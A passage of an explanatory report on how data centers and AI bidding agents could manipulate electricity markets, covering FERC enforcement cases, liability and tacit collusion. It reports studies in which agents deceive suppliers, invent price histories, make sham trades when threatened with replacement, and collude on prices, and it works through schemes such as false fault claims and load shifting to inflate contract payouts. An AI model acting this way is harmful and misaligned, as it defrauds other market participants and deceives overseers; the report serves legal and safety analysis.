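- The owner of the 200 MW site from the earlier examples could register the full 200 MW, although it can pause only 60 MW without interrupting live inference or urgent training.
- A site that has already promised its utility a 60 MW cut in return for a faster connection could sell the same 60 MW as capacity. As in FERC's account of American Efficient, the second payment would buy nothing new, although the capacity rules might allow it.

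The owner of the 200 MW site could also overstate its capacity by accident. It might sell 60 MW when most of its work is training, then switch mostly to inference before the delivery year begins. The Phoenix trial showed that the flexible share depends heavily on the mix of jobs. If the owner kept collecting payments after learning that it could no longer deliver, it would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake.

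Flexible computing doesn't make the fraud much easier. Ketchup Caddy succeeded because its capacity was spread across customers MISO hadn't tested. A large data center has its own meter, and one unannounced test would show whether it can cut 60 MW. Fast, reliable control of computing makes that test easier to pass honestly.

A single large consumer can still collect a lot of money from demand response. Linde, an industrial gas company, agreed in 2024 to repay $48.5 million over its part in a MISO programme and to pay a $10.5 million penalty. Big River Steel agreed in 2023 to repay $15.9 million and pay a $6 million penalty. Both companies settled, and Big River Steel neither admitted nor denied a violation.

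### Misreported availability

A seller can also have real equipment but misreport when it is available. Terra-Gen owned two sites in California, each with a wind farm and a battery. It sold a service called regulation down, promising to charge the batteries when CAISO signaled that the grid had too much power. Terra-Gen had to buy that power at the real-time price, so the service was expensive to provide when the price was high.

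McGuireWoods' *FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators’ Failure to Provide Value* explains how Terra-Gen avoided the cost of charging its batteries when prices rose. It claimed outages without a legitimate reason or disconnected the batteries from CAISO's automatic control. It had to pay for not following the control signal, but this cost less than charging the batteries. In an email describing the plan, an executive wrote that in such cases "we will leave the market".

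CAISO's market monitor raised the issue with Terra-Gen in 2022. The same executive then emailed colleagues that "we did violate the tariff", but three months later the company left the matter out of a compliance report to FERC. Terra-Gen admitted violating CAISO's rules and FERC's requirement to be truthful, but neither admitted nor denied manipulation.

A data center could repeat this scheme with the regulation bid described earlier. The 200 MW site offers an average draw of 150 MW and a reserve of 40 MW, so it must draw 190 MW at the strongest signal. If that lasts an hour when the price is $800 per MWh, the additional 40 MWh costs $32,000. The site finishes some work early and avoids spending $1,600 to run it overnight, so following the signal costs a net $30,400. If missing the signal costs $10,000 in charges and lost payments, the site saves $20,400 by claiming a fault.

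A data center operator may be able to make a false excuse more easily than a battery operator, because an engineer can inspect a battery that is supposed to be broken. The data center operator could claim that an urgent customer job had arrived or that some servers had failed to restart, and an outsider would need the data center's internal logs to check. A reinforcement learning controller could learn to leave the service whenever the charge for leaving was smaller than the loss from staying, without producing anything like the Terra-Gen emails.

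ERCOT restricts reporting a load as unavailable and bans provisional loads from selling regulation, which reduces the opportunity for this kind of manipulation. The risk is greater in markets without such rules.

OhmConnect and Leapfrog, two demand response aggregators in California, settled a simpler allegation by FERC that they had bid more load reduction than they could provide, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Settles with 2 DR Firms over Inflated Bids in CAISO*. CAISO requires participants to submit only bids they reasonably expect to fulfil. The same requirement applies to storage. In 2024, without admitting or denying a violation, Vista Energy Storage agreed to repay $1.67 million and pay a $1 million penalty over bids from its battery on 33 days in the summer of 2022.

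For a data center, this means the quality of the agent's forecasts matters legally as well as commercially. Before bidding, the agent has to predict how many of tomorrow's jobs can wait, and it will sometimes be wrong. An occasional shortfall is compatible with a reasonable expectation of delivering, but always bidding 60 MW and usually delivering 40 MW is much harder to defend, even if shortfall charges are low enough to make overbidding profitable.

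The case on FERC's list closest to a data center involves Stronghold Digital Mining, which ran a bitcoin mine beside an 85 MW power plant in Pennsylvania that burns coal waste. In January 2025 Stronghold and the plant's owner admitted violating PJM's rules or FERC's regulations in how they operated the mine and plant together. They repaid $678,635 and paid a penalty of $741,365. In another cryptocurrency case, which didn't involve market manipulation, Digi Power X agreed in August 2026 to pay $45,000 for connecting computing load to a New York power plant without the grid operator's approval.

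### Physical trades that benefit a financial position

A trader can accept a loss in one market to make a larger profit in another. Grid operators sell contracts, called congestion revenue rights in California and financial transmission rights in most other markets, that pay the difference between the locational prices at two points. A company that buys power at the more expensive point can use these contracts to hedge against high prices there, because they pay more as the difference grows. But if the company can also influence the difference, it has a reason to increase it.

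Deutsche Bank's energy trading arm held such contracts in California. FERC accused it of trading electricity exports to affect the contracts' value, and of mislabelling transactions in its reports to the grid operator. The exports were real trades, but FERC treated their alleged purpose as manipulative. The largest settlement on FERC's list for this kind of conduct came in 2012, when Constellation Energy Commodities Group agreed to pay a $135 million penalty and repay $110 million. FERC's staff concluded that Constellation had made trades in New York and New England to move prices for the benefit of financial contracts.

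A company with data centers at both points could move computing instead of trading exports. Suppose it uses 200 MW at point A, where power costs $40 per MWh, and 100 MW at point B, where it costs $60. It also holds contracts on 400 MW that pay the price at B minus the price at A. The line into B is full, so a more expensive local generator has to supply any extra load there. If the company moves 50 MW of computing from A to B, the price at B rises to $90 and the price at A stays at $40.

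| Per hour | Before the move | After the move | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power bill at A | $8,000 | $6,000 | −$2,000 |
| Power bill at B | $6,000 | $13,500 | +$7,500 |
| Income from contracts | $8,000 | $20,000 | +$12,000 |
| Net cost to the company | $6,000 | −$500 | −$6,500 |

The company's power bill rises by $5,500, but its contracts earn $12,000 more. Other consumers at B pay $30 more for every megawatt-hour. If they use 1,000 MW, that costs them $30,000 an hour, more than four times the company's net gain of $6,500.

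The move is profitable only if the contract position is large enough. If the contracts covered 100 MW, the same as the company's original load at B, the company would earn only $3,000 more from them and lose $2,500 overall. In this example, the scheme breaks even at about 183 MW. A position far larger than the company's load at B would therefore be a warning sign, although it wouldn't prove what the company intended.

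A computing company with many sites is well placed for this scheme because it can move jobs between cities and move them back an hour later, while an ordinary factory can't shift its demand to the other side of a full power line. The company can also give a plausible operational reason, such as free processors at B or a customer who wants faster responses there. But it needs enough flexible load to move the price and a good forecast of which lines will be full.

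The move also resembles the lawful load shifting in the Brenner simulations, where a company sent work to a more expensive zone to lower its total power bill. This move, however, raises the power bill and is profitable only because of the contracts. A bidding agent that minimised only the power bill would reject it, but one that managed both the jobs and the contracts to maximise total profit would choose it.

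## Who is liable if the software finds a manipulative strategy by itself?

The owner of the data center and the firm that submits its bids would usually be liable. Software can't be a defendant, and US law doesn't require anyone to have planned the scheme. Recklessness is enough for market manipulation, and a firm that breaks a grid operator's rules can be penalized even if it had no bad intent. The hardest case is an agent that moves prices with real purchases that no rule forbids and nobody had reason to expect. None of the FERC cases in the previous section involved software that found a scheme on its own, so any account of how the law would apply is partly a prediction.

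### Can a learning agent find manipulation unprompted?

Learning agents have found manipulative strategies by themselves in simulated financial markets. Some earlier research gave an agent ready-made manipulative moves and tested when it would use them. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) instead let a reinforcement learning agent choose any quantity to buy or sell at each of 21 steps. The agent had to start and finish with no holdings, so on average it could profit only from its own effect on the price.

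In this market, a large order moves the price much less than many small orders of the same total size. Twenty one-unit purchases raise the price by a total of 20 increments, but a single 20-unit sale lowers it by only about 1.35. A trader can therefore buy slowly and sell everything near the peak price. The agent did this after 500 practice rounds, buying throughout the first 20 time steps and selling at the last.

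In 1,000 new simulations, the agent made a small, statistically significant profit when random price movements were low or moderate, but not when they were high. A conventional method that was given the correct price formula, but estimated its parameters from 500 sample orders, lost money on average at all three levels of price movement.

Tsaknaki and colleagues built the market so that manipulation would be profitable, and their reward formula also favoured buying at each step. When they reversed the formula's sign, the agent sold first and bought at the end. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a simple profit goal would have led to the same strategy.

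The trick wouldn't work in economic dispatch, because the grid operator recalculates the price from current bids every few minutes, so earlier purchases don't keep it high. With a baseline, however, later payments depend on past behavior. An agent that accepts a small cost on the days when the baseline is measured to earn more afterwards is solving a similar problem.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), from Michael Wellman's research group, studied a simulated trader with a stake in a benchmark, a reference price calculated from market trades. One version of the trader learned its strategy by deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation cost the trader money in the market itself but earned it more on the benchmark, at the expense of whoever held the opposite position. The congestion contract scheme in the previous section has the same structure. The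 trader had a motive to manipulate because its payoff included the benchmark. A bidding agent would have a similar motive if its owner had it manage both computing and congestion contracts.

*Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) derives the conditions under which a learning algorithm will start spoofing, which means placing orders it intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Data from the Nasdaq stock exchange met those conditions, so the paper predicts spoofing there but does not document a case of it. US grid operators' auctions use sealed bids, so a data center has no visible queue of orders to distort, but Europe's continuous intraday electricity markets have a visible queue.

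### Language-model agents running simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a benchmark in which a language model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. *Vending-Bench 2* scores the model only on its final bank balance. Andon Labs (2026), in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, describes tests in which each model started with $500 and ran the business six times on its own. It reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fabricated supplier bids and ignored customers who were owed refunds.

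The agents sometimes had goals besides profit. The web page *Andon Labs*, which summarises a safety document from Anthropic, describes a prompt warning agents in the competitive version of the benchmark that they would be shut down if they underperformed.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, measured how common deception was in that version. They classified 2,583 emails between agents, from 20 simulated years and 13 models, and found that 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About 65% of those emails made false factual claims. The instructions they could check neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The models that earned the most were no more likely to mislead than the others.

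Much of this may not have been deliberate. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records, and in 73% of cases the agent had read those records within the previous simulated day. Summaries of the agents' reasoning confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of 218 flagged emails, and in none of the 131 false factual claims among them. The true number could be higher because the summaries leave out some reasoning. If a bidding agent overstated its available load, a regulator would likewise find it easier to prove that the statement was false than to prove why the agent made it.

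*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to pressure. Six language-model agents ran farms, roasters and shops in a simulated coffee trade. The researchers observed no misconduct when the agents simply maximised profit for 90 days. They then told both roasters to reach a revenue target in 30 days or be replaced, and said that the method was "fully your decision".

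GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other the same coffee at an inflated price so that both could record the revenue. In one run, each sold the other 30 kg for $30,000, about 60 times the market price. The table shows in how many of three runs the firms completed such trades.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, with stock revalued at the end |
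| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters most for electricity. Revaluing leftover stock at recent market prices made the sham trades unprofitable, so the two GPT-6 Astra agents targeted the market price instead. They stopped selling specialty coffee to shops, whose purchases set that price, and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept. In an electricity market, inflating a baseline similarly changes the data used to calculate a payment.

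Adding one sentence to the prompt that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the inflated trades. Each condition had only three runs, so the counts are rough. A data center in a grid operator's auction can't choose its trading partner, so it couldn't copy the coffee trades directly.

### What the law requires

Section 222 of the Federal Power Act bans manipulative or deceptive devices in connection with wholesale electricity. FERC's rule 1c.2 puts the ban into effect. In its Ketchup Caddy order, FERC describes three elements:

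- a fraudulent scheme, a false statement or misleading omission about something important, or conduct that operates as a fraud
- intent, knowledge or recklessness
- a connection to a transaction that FERC regulates

Selling demand response to a grid operator under FERC's jurisdiction meets the last requirement, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2016 that FERC can regulate wholesale demand response. A site that only cuts its own retail bill is less clearly covered by the rule.

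The order adds that a firm can commit fraud without breaking any tariff rule. Even open purchases on an exchange can be fraudulent if the trader makes them with manipulative intent. FERC can infer that intent from the circumstances, because people rarely admit it.

Other rules require less proof about what anyone was thinking.

| Rule | What it forbids | State of mind required |
| --- | --- | --- |
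| Grid operator's tariff | Breaking the market rules that FERC approved | Usually none |
| FERC's accuracy rule for sellers | Giving false or misleading information to FERC, a grid operator or a market monitor | None, but due diligence is a defence |
| Texas rule 25.503, for ERCOT | Harming reliability or the proper accounting for electricity, including by fraud or by selling services the firm can't or won't provide | Often none, but the firm can prove a defence |
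| REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets | Trading that gives misleading signals or sets an artificial price | None for most completed manipulation, but intention for an attempt |

The accuracy rule covers sellers that FERC has authorised to charge market prices. A data center that sells only demand response may fall outside it, although the rule may still cover the firm that bids on its behalf.

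In Texas, a firm can defend itself by proving that its conduct had a legitimate business purpose and that it neither knew of the harm nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Where applicable, it can instead prove that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct. Because the burden of proof is on the firm, showing that the software chose the strategy would not be a sufficient defence by itself.

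REMIT covers large consumers' supply contracts as well as trading between energy companies. The threshold for consumers is a capacity to use 600 GWh a year, which a data center drawing a steady 200 MW exceeds by using 1,752 GWh.

Intent still affects how FERC applies its tariff rules. The Federal Power Act allows penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, before adjustment for inflation, for tariff breaches as well as manipulation. But FERC doesn't pursue every breach, and it considers action especially important when a breach is intentional and costs the market a lot of money. An accidental breach by an agent might therefore lead only to repayment, or to no action at all.

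### The argument for a liability gap

Tsaknaki and colleagues cite legal scholars who warned in 2021 that autonomous trading challenges rules designed around human intent. Applied to a bidding agent, the argument goes as follows:

1. Manipulation under section 222 requires intent, knowledge or recklessness.
2. Software has no state of mind that the law recognises.
3. A company's state of mind is that of the people who act for it.
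4. The agent found the scheme through training, and no one at the company designed it, expected it or knew about it.
5. No one therefore had the required state of mind, and the company didn't commit manipulation, although a human trader who did the same thing would have.

The first three premises are sound. FERC attributed intent to Ketchup Caddy, for example, because its co-owner Philip Mango had intended the fraud and acted for the company. The fourth premise is much harder to establish. Even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can be reckless about a scheme whose details nobody foresaw.

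### Recklessness and later knowledge

FERC modelled its rule on the main anti-fraud rule in US securities law. Courts applying that rule require more than ordinary carelessness. They describe recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger either known to the person or so obvious that the person must have been aware of it.

An owner that gives an agent the baseline formula, rewards it for demand response payments and never checks how it behaves on measuring days would have trouble meeting that standard of care. FERC has published cases about inflated baselines since 2013, and the simulations above are a further warning. The CoffeeBench result also makes it harder to excuse an owner who gives a language-model agent an aggressive target without mentioning fraud, since a single sentence made such a difference. An optimiser can't follow written instructions, so its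 owner would have to put the prohibition into the objective or the constraints.

If an owner tested its agent on many scenarios and the agent later found an unfamiliar scheme, the owner could reasonably argue that the danger wasn't obvious. An owner can't predict from experiments with stocks and coffee which flaw in a grid operator's rules its own agent will exploit.

That answer holds only until the results come in. If a site receives payment for a 20 MW reduction on a day when its load didn't fall, anyone who compares the payment with the meter data can see something is wrong. An owner who then lets the agent continue is acting knowingly. Refusing to check the results may not protect the owner either. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.

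Learning about the strategy later doesn't make the first episode intentional. An agent could earn a large sum in one heat wave and stop before anyone reads the settlement statement. A manipulation claim over that episode would rest on recklessness before deployment.

### What a program's design can prove

In 2011, Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, hired a programmer to write two trading programs. Each placed a small order that Coscia wanted to fill and large orders on the other side of the market to create a false impression of supply or demand. The programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or sooner if another trader began to fill a large order or finished filling the small one. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders went through, compared with 0.08% of the large ones.

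Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). The programmer had testified that the program was designed to avoid filling the large orders. Letting a computer place the orders didn't protect Coscia, because the conditions for cancelling them showed his intent.

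This reasoning applies easily to a controller with fixed rules, because a rule such as "run batch jobs from 2 to 6 p.m. on measuring days" has no obvious purpose except to raise the baseline. It also works fairly well for an optimiser, because an investigator can remove the baseline payments from the objective and see whether the jobs move back to the night.

Intent is harder to prove with a reinforcement learning controller, because no one wrote the rule it follows. The evidence would have to come from choices people made, such as the reward formula, the training scenarios and which version they released. If the team trained ten versions and kept the most profitable one after seeing that it shifted load into the measuring days, the case would look much like Coscia's. If the team saw only a profit figure, the design would be weaker evidence of intent.

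### Where a gap remains

Tariff duties cover much of what the manipulation rule might miss. An agent that offers load it can't reduce may breach the tariff even if everyone at the company acted honestly. But a tariff breach requires a rule that forbids the conduct, and agents are likely to profit from conduct that the rule writers didn't foresee.

FERC's manipulation rule, rule 1c.2, is easier to apply when the scheme includes a false statement. Someone who makes such a statement recklessly can violate the rule without intending to distort the market. If the scheme consists only of real trades, FERC has to show that the trades had a manipulative purpose, and it is hard to say what it would mean to be reckless about a purpose.

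In the congestion contract example, the company actually moves its computing to the more expensive point, and no one has lied. If a person chose the move to raise the contracts' value, FERC could call it manipulation. If an agent chose it while maximising total profit, FERC would have to find that purpose in the owner's decisions. An owner who bought contracts for four times its load at that point and gave one agent control of both would need to explain why. An owner might have a good defence if its hedge was modest and the agent had recently been retrained. There is therefore a gap in liability, but it is narrower than the five-step argument implies.

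### An agent that learns to inflate a baseline

Suppose an agent learns the baseline scheme from the previous section. It moves night-time jobs into the afternoons of the measuring days and collects $40,000 for a reduction that never happens. The offer to reduce load is a false statement, because the site has nothing extra running to cut. If the site sells to a grid operator under FERC's jurisdiction, the connection to a regulated sale is also clear, so the dispute would be about state of mind.

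| What people at the company did | Likely result under rule 1c.2 |
| --- | --- |
| Told the agent to raise the baseline | Intentional manipulation |
| Saw the jobs move during a test and released the agent anyway | Knowing manipulation |
| Rewarded the agent for baseline payments and never tested the measuring days | A strong but disputable case for recklessness |
| Tested those days, found nothing, then stopped the agent and reported the first false payment | Probably no manipulation, though the company may have to repay the money |

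The careful company in the last row could also use the due diligence defence in Texas, but the company that never tested its software would struggle to. Under REMIT, whether a company's offers gave a misleading signal about demand would matter more than what the company knew.

A language-model agent might leave more evidence than other kinds of software. If it writes in its notes that running jobs at 2 p.m. will raise the baseline, and a manager had access to those notes, the company would find it harder to claim ignorance. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that an agent often won't write down its reason for a false claim, so a lack of incriminating notes doesn't prove that it acted innocently.

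### Owner, software vendor or bidder?

The firm that submits the bids would normally be the one held liable for a tariff breach. According to FERC's settlement with Voltus, aggregators are market participants under MISO's tariff, which binds them directly. ERCOT similarly holds the scheduling entity responsible for its bids. A firm that automatically forwards an agent's bids would still be responsible for them to the grid operator, although its contract might let it recover the cost from the data center.

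Liability for manipulation, by contrast, depends on what each firm knew. In the Rumford case, FERC penalized the paper mill and its consultancy but not Constellation NewEnergy, which had enrolled the mill without knowing about the scheme. An aggregator that unknowingly passes on a data center's false baseline would probably be treated the same way, until the payments became suspicious.

The data center's owner is the most likely defendant in a manipulation case because it chooses the agent's objective, controls the computing jobs and keeps most of the money. Section 222 covers any entity that uses a deceptive device "directly or indirectly", which plausibly includes one that does so through software.

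Rule 1c.2 applies to any entity, so it can also cover a software vendor. A vendor that charges a percentage of market revenue earns more when the payments are inflated, as the Rumford consultancy did. The vendor may also see the same pattern at dozens of sites before any one owner notices it. If it keeps selling the agent after seeing the pattern, it would have trouble denying recklessness.

Selling software that someone else misuses is a weaker basis for liability. In 2019, US prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written a program for the spoofer Navinder Sarao. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. Todd Meinershagen, the programmer behind Ketchup Caddy, fared worse, even though Mango admitted keeping him "in the dark" about whether customers had agreed to take part. But Meinershagen owned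 half the company, unlike an outside vendor, and his tool bypassed a website's check that he had permission to see customers' data.

Individual managers can face penalties too. Gregg Dixon agreed to pay $1 million of the Voltus penalties himself and to leave the board. The case concerned registrations that employees had made at his direction or with his consent. With a bidding agent, the equivalent person might be whoever approved its release or decided to keep it running.

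Splitting the work among several firms makes recklessness harder to prove. The owner sees which jobs moved, the bidding firm sees the payments, and the vendor knows how it trained the agent. Each could honestly miss a scheme that a single company with all of this information would have had no excuse for missing.

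## Can independent bidding agents learn to collude?

In simulations, learning agents with separate owners have kept prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being instructed to cooperate. Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning coordination that raises competitors' joint profit without any agreement. According to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), current enforcement of competition law doesn't cover algorithms that arrive at this outcome by themselves. The evidence for electricity comes from simulated generators and batteries, and there is less of it than for retail pricing.

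### How rivals coordinate without communicating

Suppose two data centers sell reserves to the same grid operator. Each can provide 60 MW for the hour at a cost of $5 per MW, but the operator needs only 50 MW. If they offer the same price, they split the sale.

| Offers per MW | Site 1's profit | Site 2's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both at $20 | $375 | $375 |
| Site 1 at $19, site 2 at $20 | $700 | $0 |
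| Both at $6 | $25 | $25 |

In a single auction, each site would undercut the other until the price was close to $5. Repeated auctions change the incentive if the agents keep a record of past prices. Suppose site 2 responds to an undercut by offering at $6 for the next few hours, and site 1 has to match it. Site 1 gains $325 in the first hour but loses $350 in each hour of the price war, so the undercut costs it money overall. Both sites then go back to $20. Economists call the low-price phase a punishment, but the software only has to learn that undercutting leads to lower profits later.

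In general, let C be a site's profit per round while both keep the price high, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and P its profit per round in a price war that never ends. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar earned one round later. Undercutting doesn't pay if

C ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ D + δP ÷ (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − P)

In the example, the threshold is 325 ÷ 675 = 0.48. When rounds are five minutes or an hour apart, a dollar in the next round is worth almost exactly a dollar now, so the owners' impatience doesn't prevent collusion. The agents still have to settle on the same high price and detect undercutting. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* lists conditions that help: few participants, similar positions, frequent interaction and open information. A market that clears every five minutes and publishes its prices partly meets the last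 two.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that software could learn this pattern by trial and error. They simulated two firms that set prices using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. Each firm chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices. Prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut for a single round, its rival also cut its price, and then both prices rose again.

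Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. The average price was two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. After one agent was forced to undercut the other, the rival's price fell on average to about the competitive level, and the pair usually returned to its earlier prices within about five rounds.

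### Four generators on a small grid

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for the same behavior in an electricity market. Their simulated grid has seven buses and four generators of 35 to 42 MW, each with its own reinforcement learning agent. In each round, an agent chooses how steeply its bid curve rises above its true cost, and economic dispatch sets the locational prices. The agent then observes its own output, its own profit, and the price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids.

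The study covers 18 environments, which combine three levels of demand and three degrees of difference between the generators' costs, each with and without limits on the power lines. The agents trained for 100,000 rounds in each environment, and the researchers measured prices over the last 10,000. Without line limits, prices were only modestly above the level that honest bids would produce. With line limits, the markups were much larger and tended to grow when demand was higher or the generators' costs were more alike.

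Prices can be high without collusion. A generator behind a full line, like C in the earlier example, can charge more on its own because nobody else can deliver the power. To distinguish this market power from collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected three environments, all with line limits, and ran three tests on each.

The researchers tested for punishment by forcing one generator to submit the bid that would earn it the most in the current round if its rivals repeated their last bids. Colluding rivals should respond by lowering their bids, which reduces the deviating generator's profit, and later return to their old bids. When demand was low, all three rivals did this if costs differed widely. If costs differed moderately, two did, which was enough to hurt the deviating generator. The third barely changed its bids, perhaps because the other two were already punishing the deviation.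 When demand was medium, the rivals didn't respond this way, and the deviating generator kept its gain.

In the short-sightedness test, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. Such agents can't sustain a threat, so the researchers expected prices to fall, but they found no consistent fall. When they again forced a deviation in the two low-demand environments, the agents no longer punished it. The researchers count this as support for collusion, which is reasonable, but the agents kept bidding high without collusion, which suggests that it added little to the price. Full lines probably explain much of the markup in all three environments.

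In the best-response test, the generators started from their learned bids and took turns switching to the bid that was most profitable given the others' current bids. In both low-demand environments, the first generators to switch gained, but as the others responded, profits generally fell below their starting level. This is what one would expect if the agents had been holding back from competing. The medium-demand environment didn't show this pattern.

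| Environment | Rivals punished a deviation | Effect of short-sightedness | Competing lowered profits | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | Punishment vanished, bids stayed high | Yes | Collusion and full lines |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Yes, two of three rivals | Punishment vanished, bids stayed high | Yes | Collusion and full lines |
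| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | Little change | No | Full lines |

The researchers chose the environments that looked most suspicious, so two out of three isn't an estimate of how common collusion would be. The agents also weren't fully independent during training, because the software that evaluated each agent's bids could use information about the whole market, which rival companies wouldn't share. Demand, costs and line limits stayed fixed within each environment, so any change in price came from a change in bids.

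### Rival battery fleets

Data centers are more comparable to batteries than to generators, because they too can shift their purchases from expensive hours to cheap ones. Abada and Lambin, in *Algorithms in Power Markets*, simulated a few companies that each operated batteries for many households. Each company used Q-learning and learned only from past market prices and its own results. The companies systematically earned more than they would have in a competitive market, and this reduced overall welfare.

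An early summary of the work called these outcomes collusive. Abada and Lambin's published article, *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), calls them "seemingly collusive" and argues that they could result from imperfect exploration. The agents may have stopped trying other strategies before they learned that competing would be profitable.

### Language models as rivals

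A language model doesn't have to learn a market from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for rival firms. They told each agent to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that the competitor was software. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They were higher when the prompt repeated the emphasis on long-term profit than when it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales.

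The researchers also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They reset a simulation partway through and replaced an agent's notes with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes, so concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices. In an August 2026 revision, they reported similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

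*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such coordination breaks down. It varied one market feature at a time, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
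| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

With five sellers, the price fell almost to the competitive level. A regional electricity market usually has many more sellers, but only two or three of them may be able to relieve a particular congested transmission line.

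Prices also depend on how an owner connects the model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two designs in a market with identical products. Agents that received the full history of rivals' prices and chose one price each round kept prices high. Agents that received a summary and updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who checked only the prompt and the underlying model could therefore miss the cause of a high price.

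The language-model experiment closest to an electricity market involves households with solar panels. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated a local auction with ten buyers and ten sellers, all run by GPT-5-mini. Buyers could instead buy from a utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and sellers could sell to it at 10 cents. Over 100 rounds, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 cents, compared with a theoretical equilibrium of 15 cents. The sellers kept asking for slightly more, and the buyers kept accepting because the price was still below the utility's. The study didn't test how sellers would respond if one of them undercut the others, so each seller may have been exploiting the buyers independently rather than colluding.

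### Would it happen in a working market?

Calvano's agents needed about a million rounds to learn to collude, which is 114 years of hourly prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more modern algorithm and reduced this to about 50,000 rounds, or almost six years. With five-minute dispatch, 50,000 rounds would take only 174 days if agents could revise their bids every five minutes. But high prices were stable against one-round deviations in only 36% of Frick's tests.

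Language models need far less time. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) demonstrates tacit collusion in runs of 300 rounds, even though the agents initially expected competitive prices. In electricity markets, 300 rounds would take 25 hours of five-minute dispatch or about ten months of daily auctions. Slow training is therefore a much weaker objection to the newer experiments than to the earliest ones.

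Another objection is that most experiments pair agents that are identical or have trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning in trained Q-learning agents and matched agents from different pairs, the price markup fell by 80%. Owners who trained their agents separately in simulators would face the same problem, at least until the agents had adapted to each other in the real market. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, also found that high profits for all agents were hard to reach when the agents' settings differed, although a more complex agent that modelled its rivals' behavior could restore them.

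Using different language models offers less protection against collusion. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that groups of sellers running different models weren't always less prone to collude than groups running the same model. Even this protection is missing when rivals buy the same bidding software, as some Australian battery owners do.

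The most serious doubt is whether the agents are colluding or have just learned badly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that agents responded to a forced price increase the same way as to an undercut, which is odd if the response is a punishment. In nine out of ten pairs, the agents' learned rules led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from any starting point. Prices in those pairs would therefore have returned to their high level after any disturbance, not only an undercut. A one-round undercut was usually unprofitable, but the best possible deviation, which the agents had never found, raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average.

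Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's punishment test has a similar weakness because it forced only one kind of deviation. Their best-response test shows that competition would have left the generators worse off, but it can't show whether the agents passed up short-term gains because of the consequences or because they never discovered those gains.

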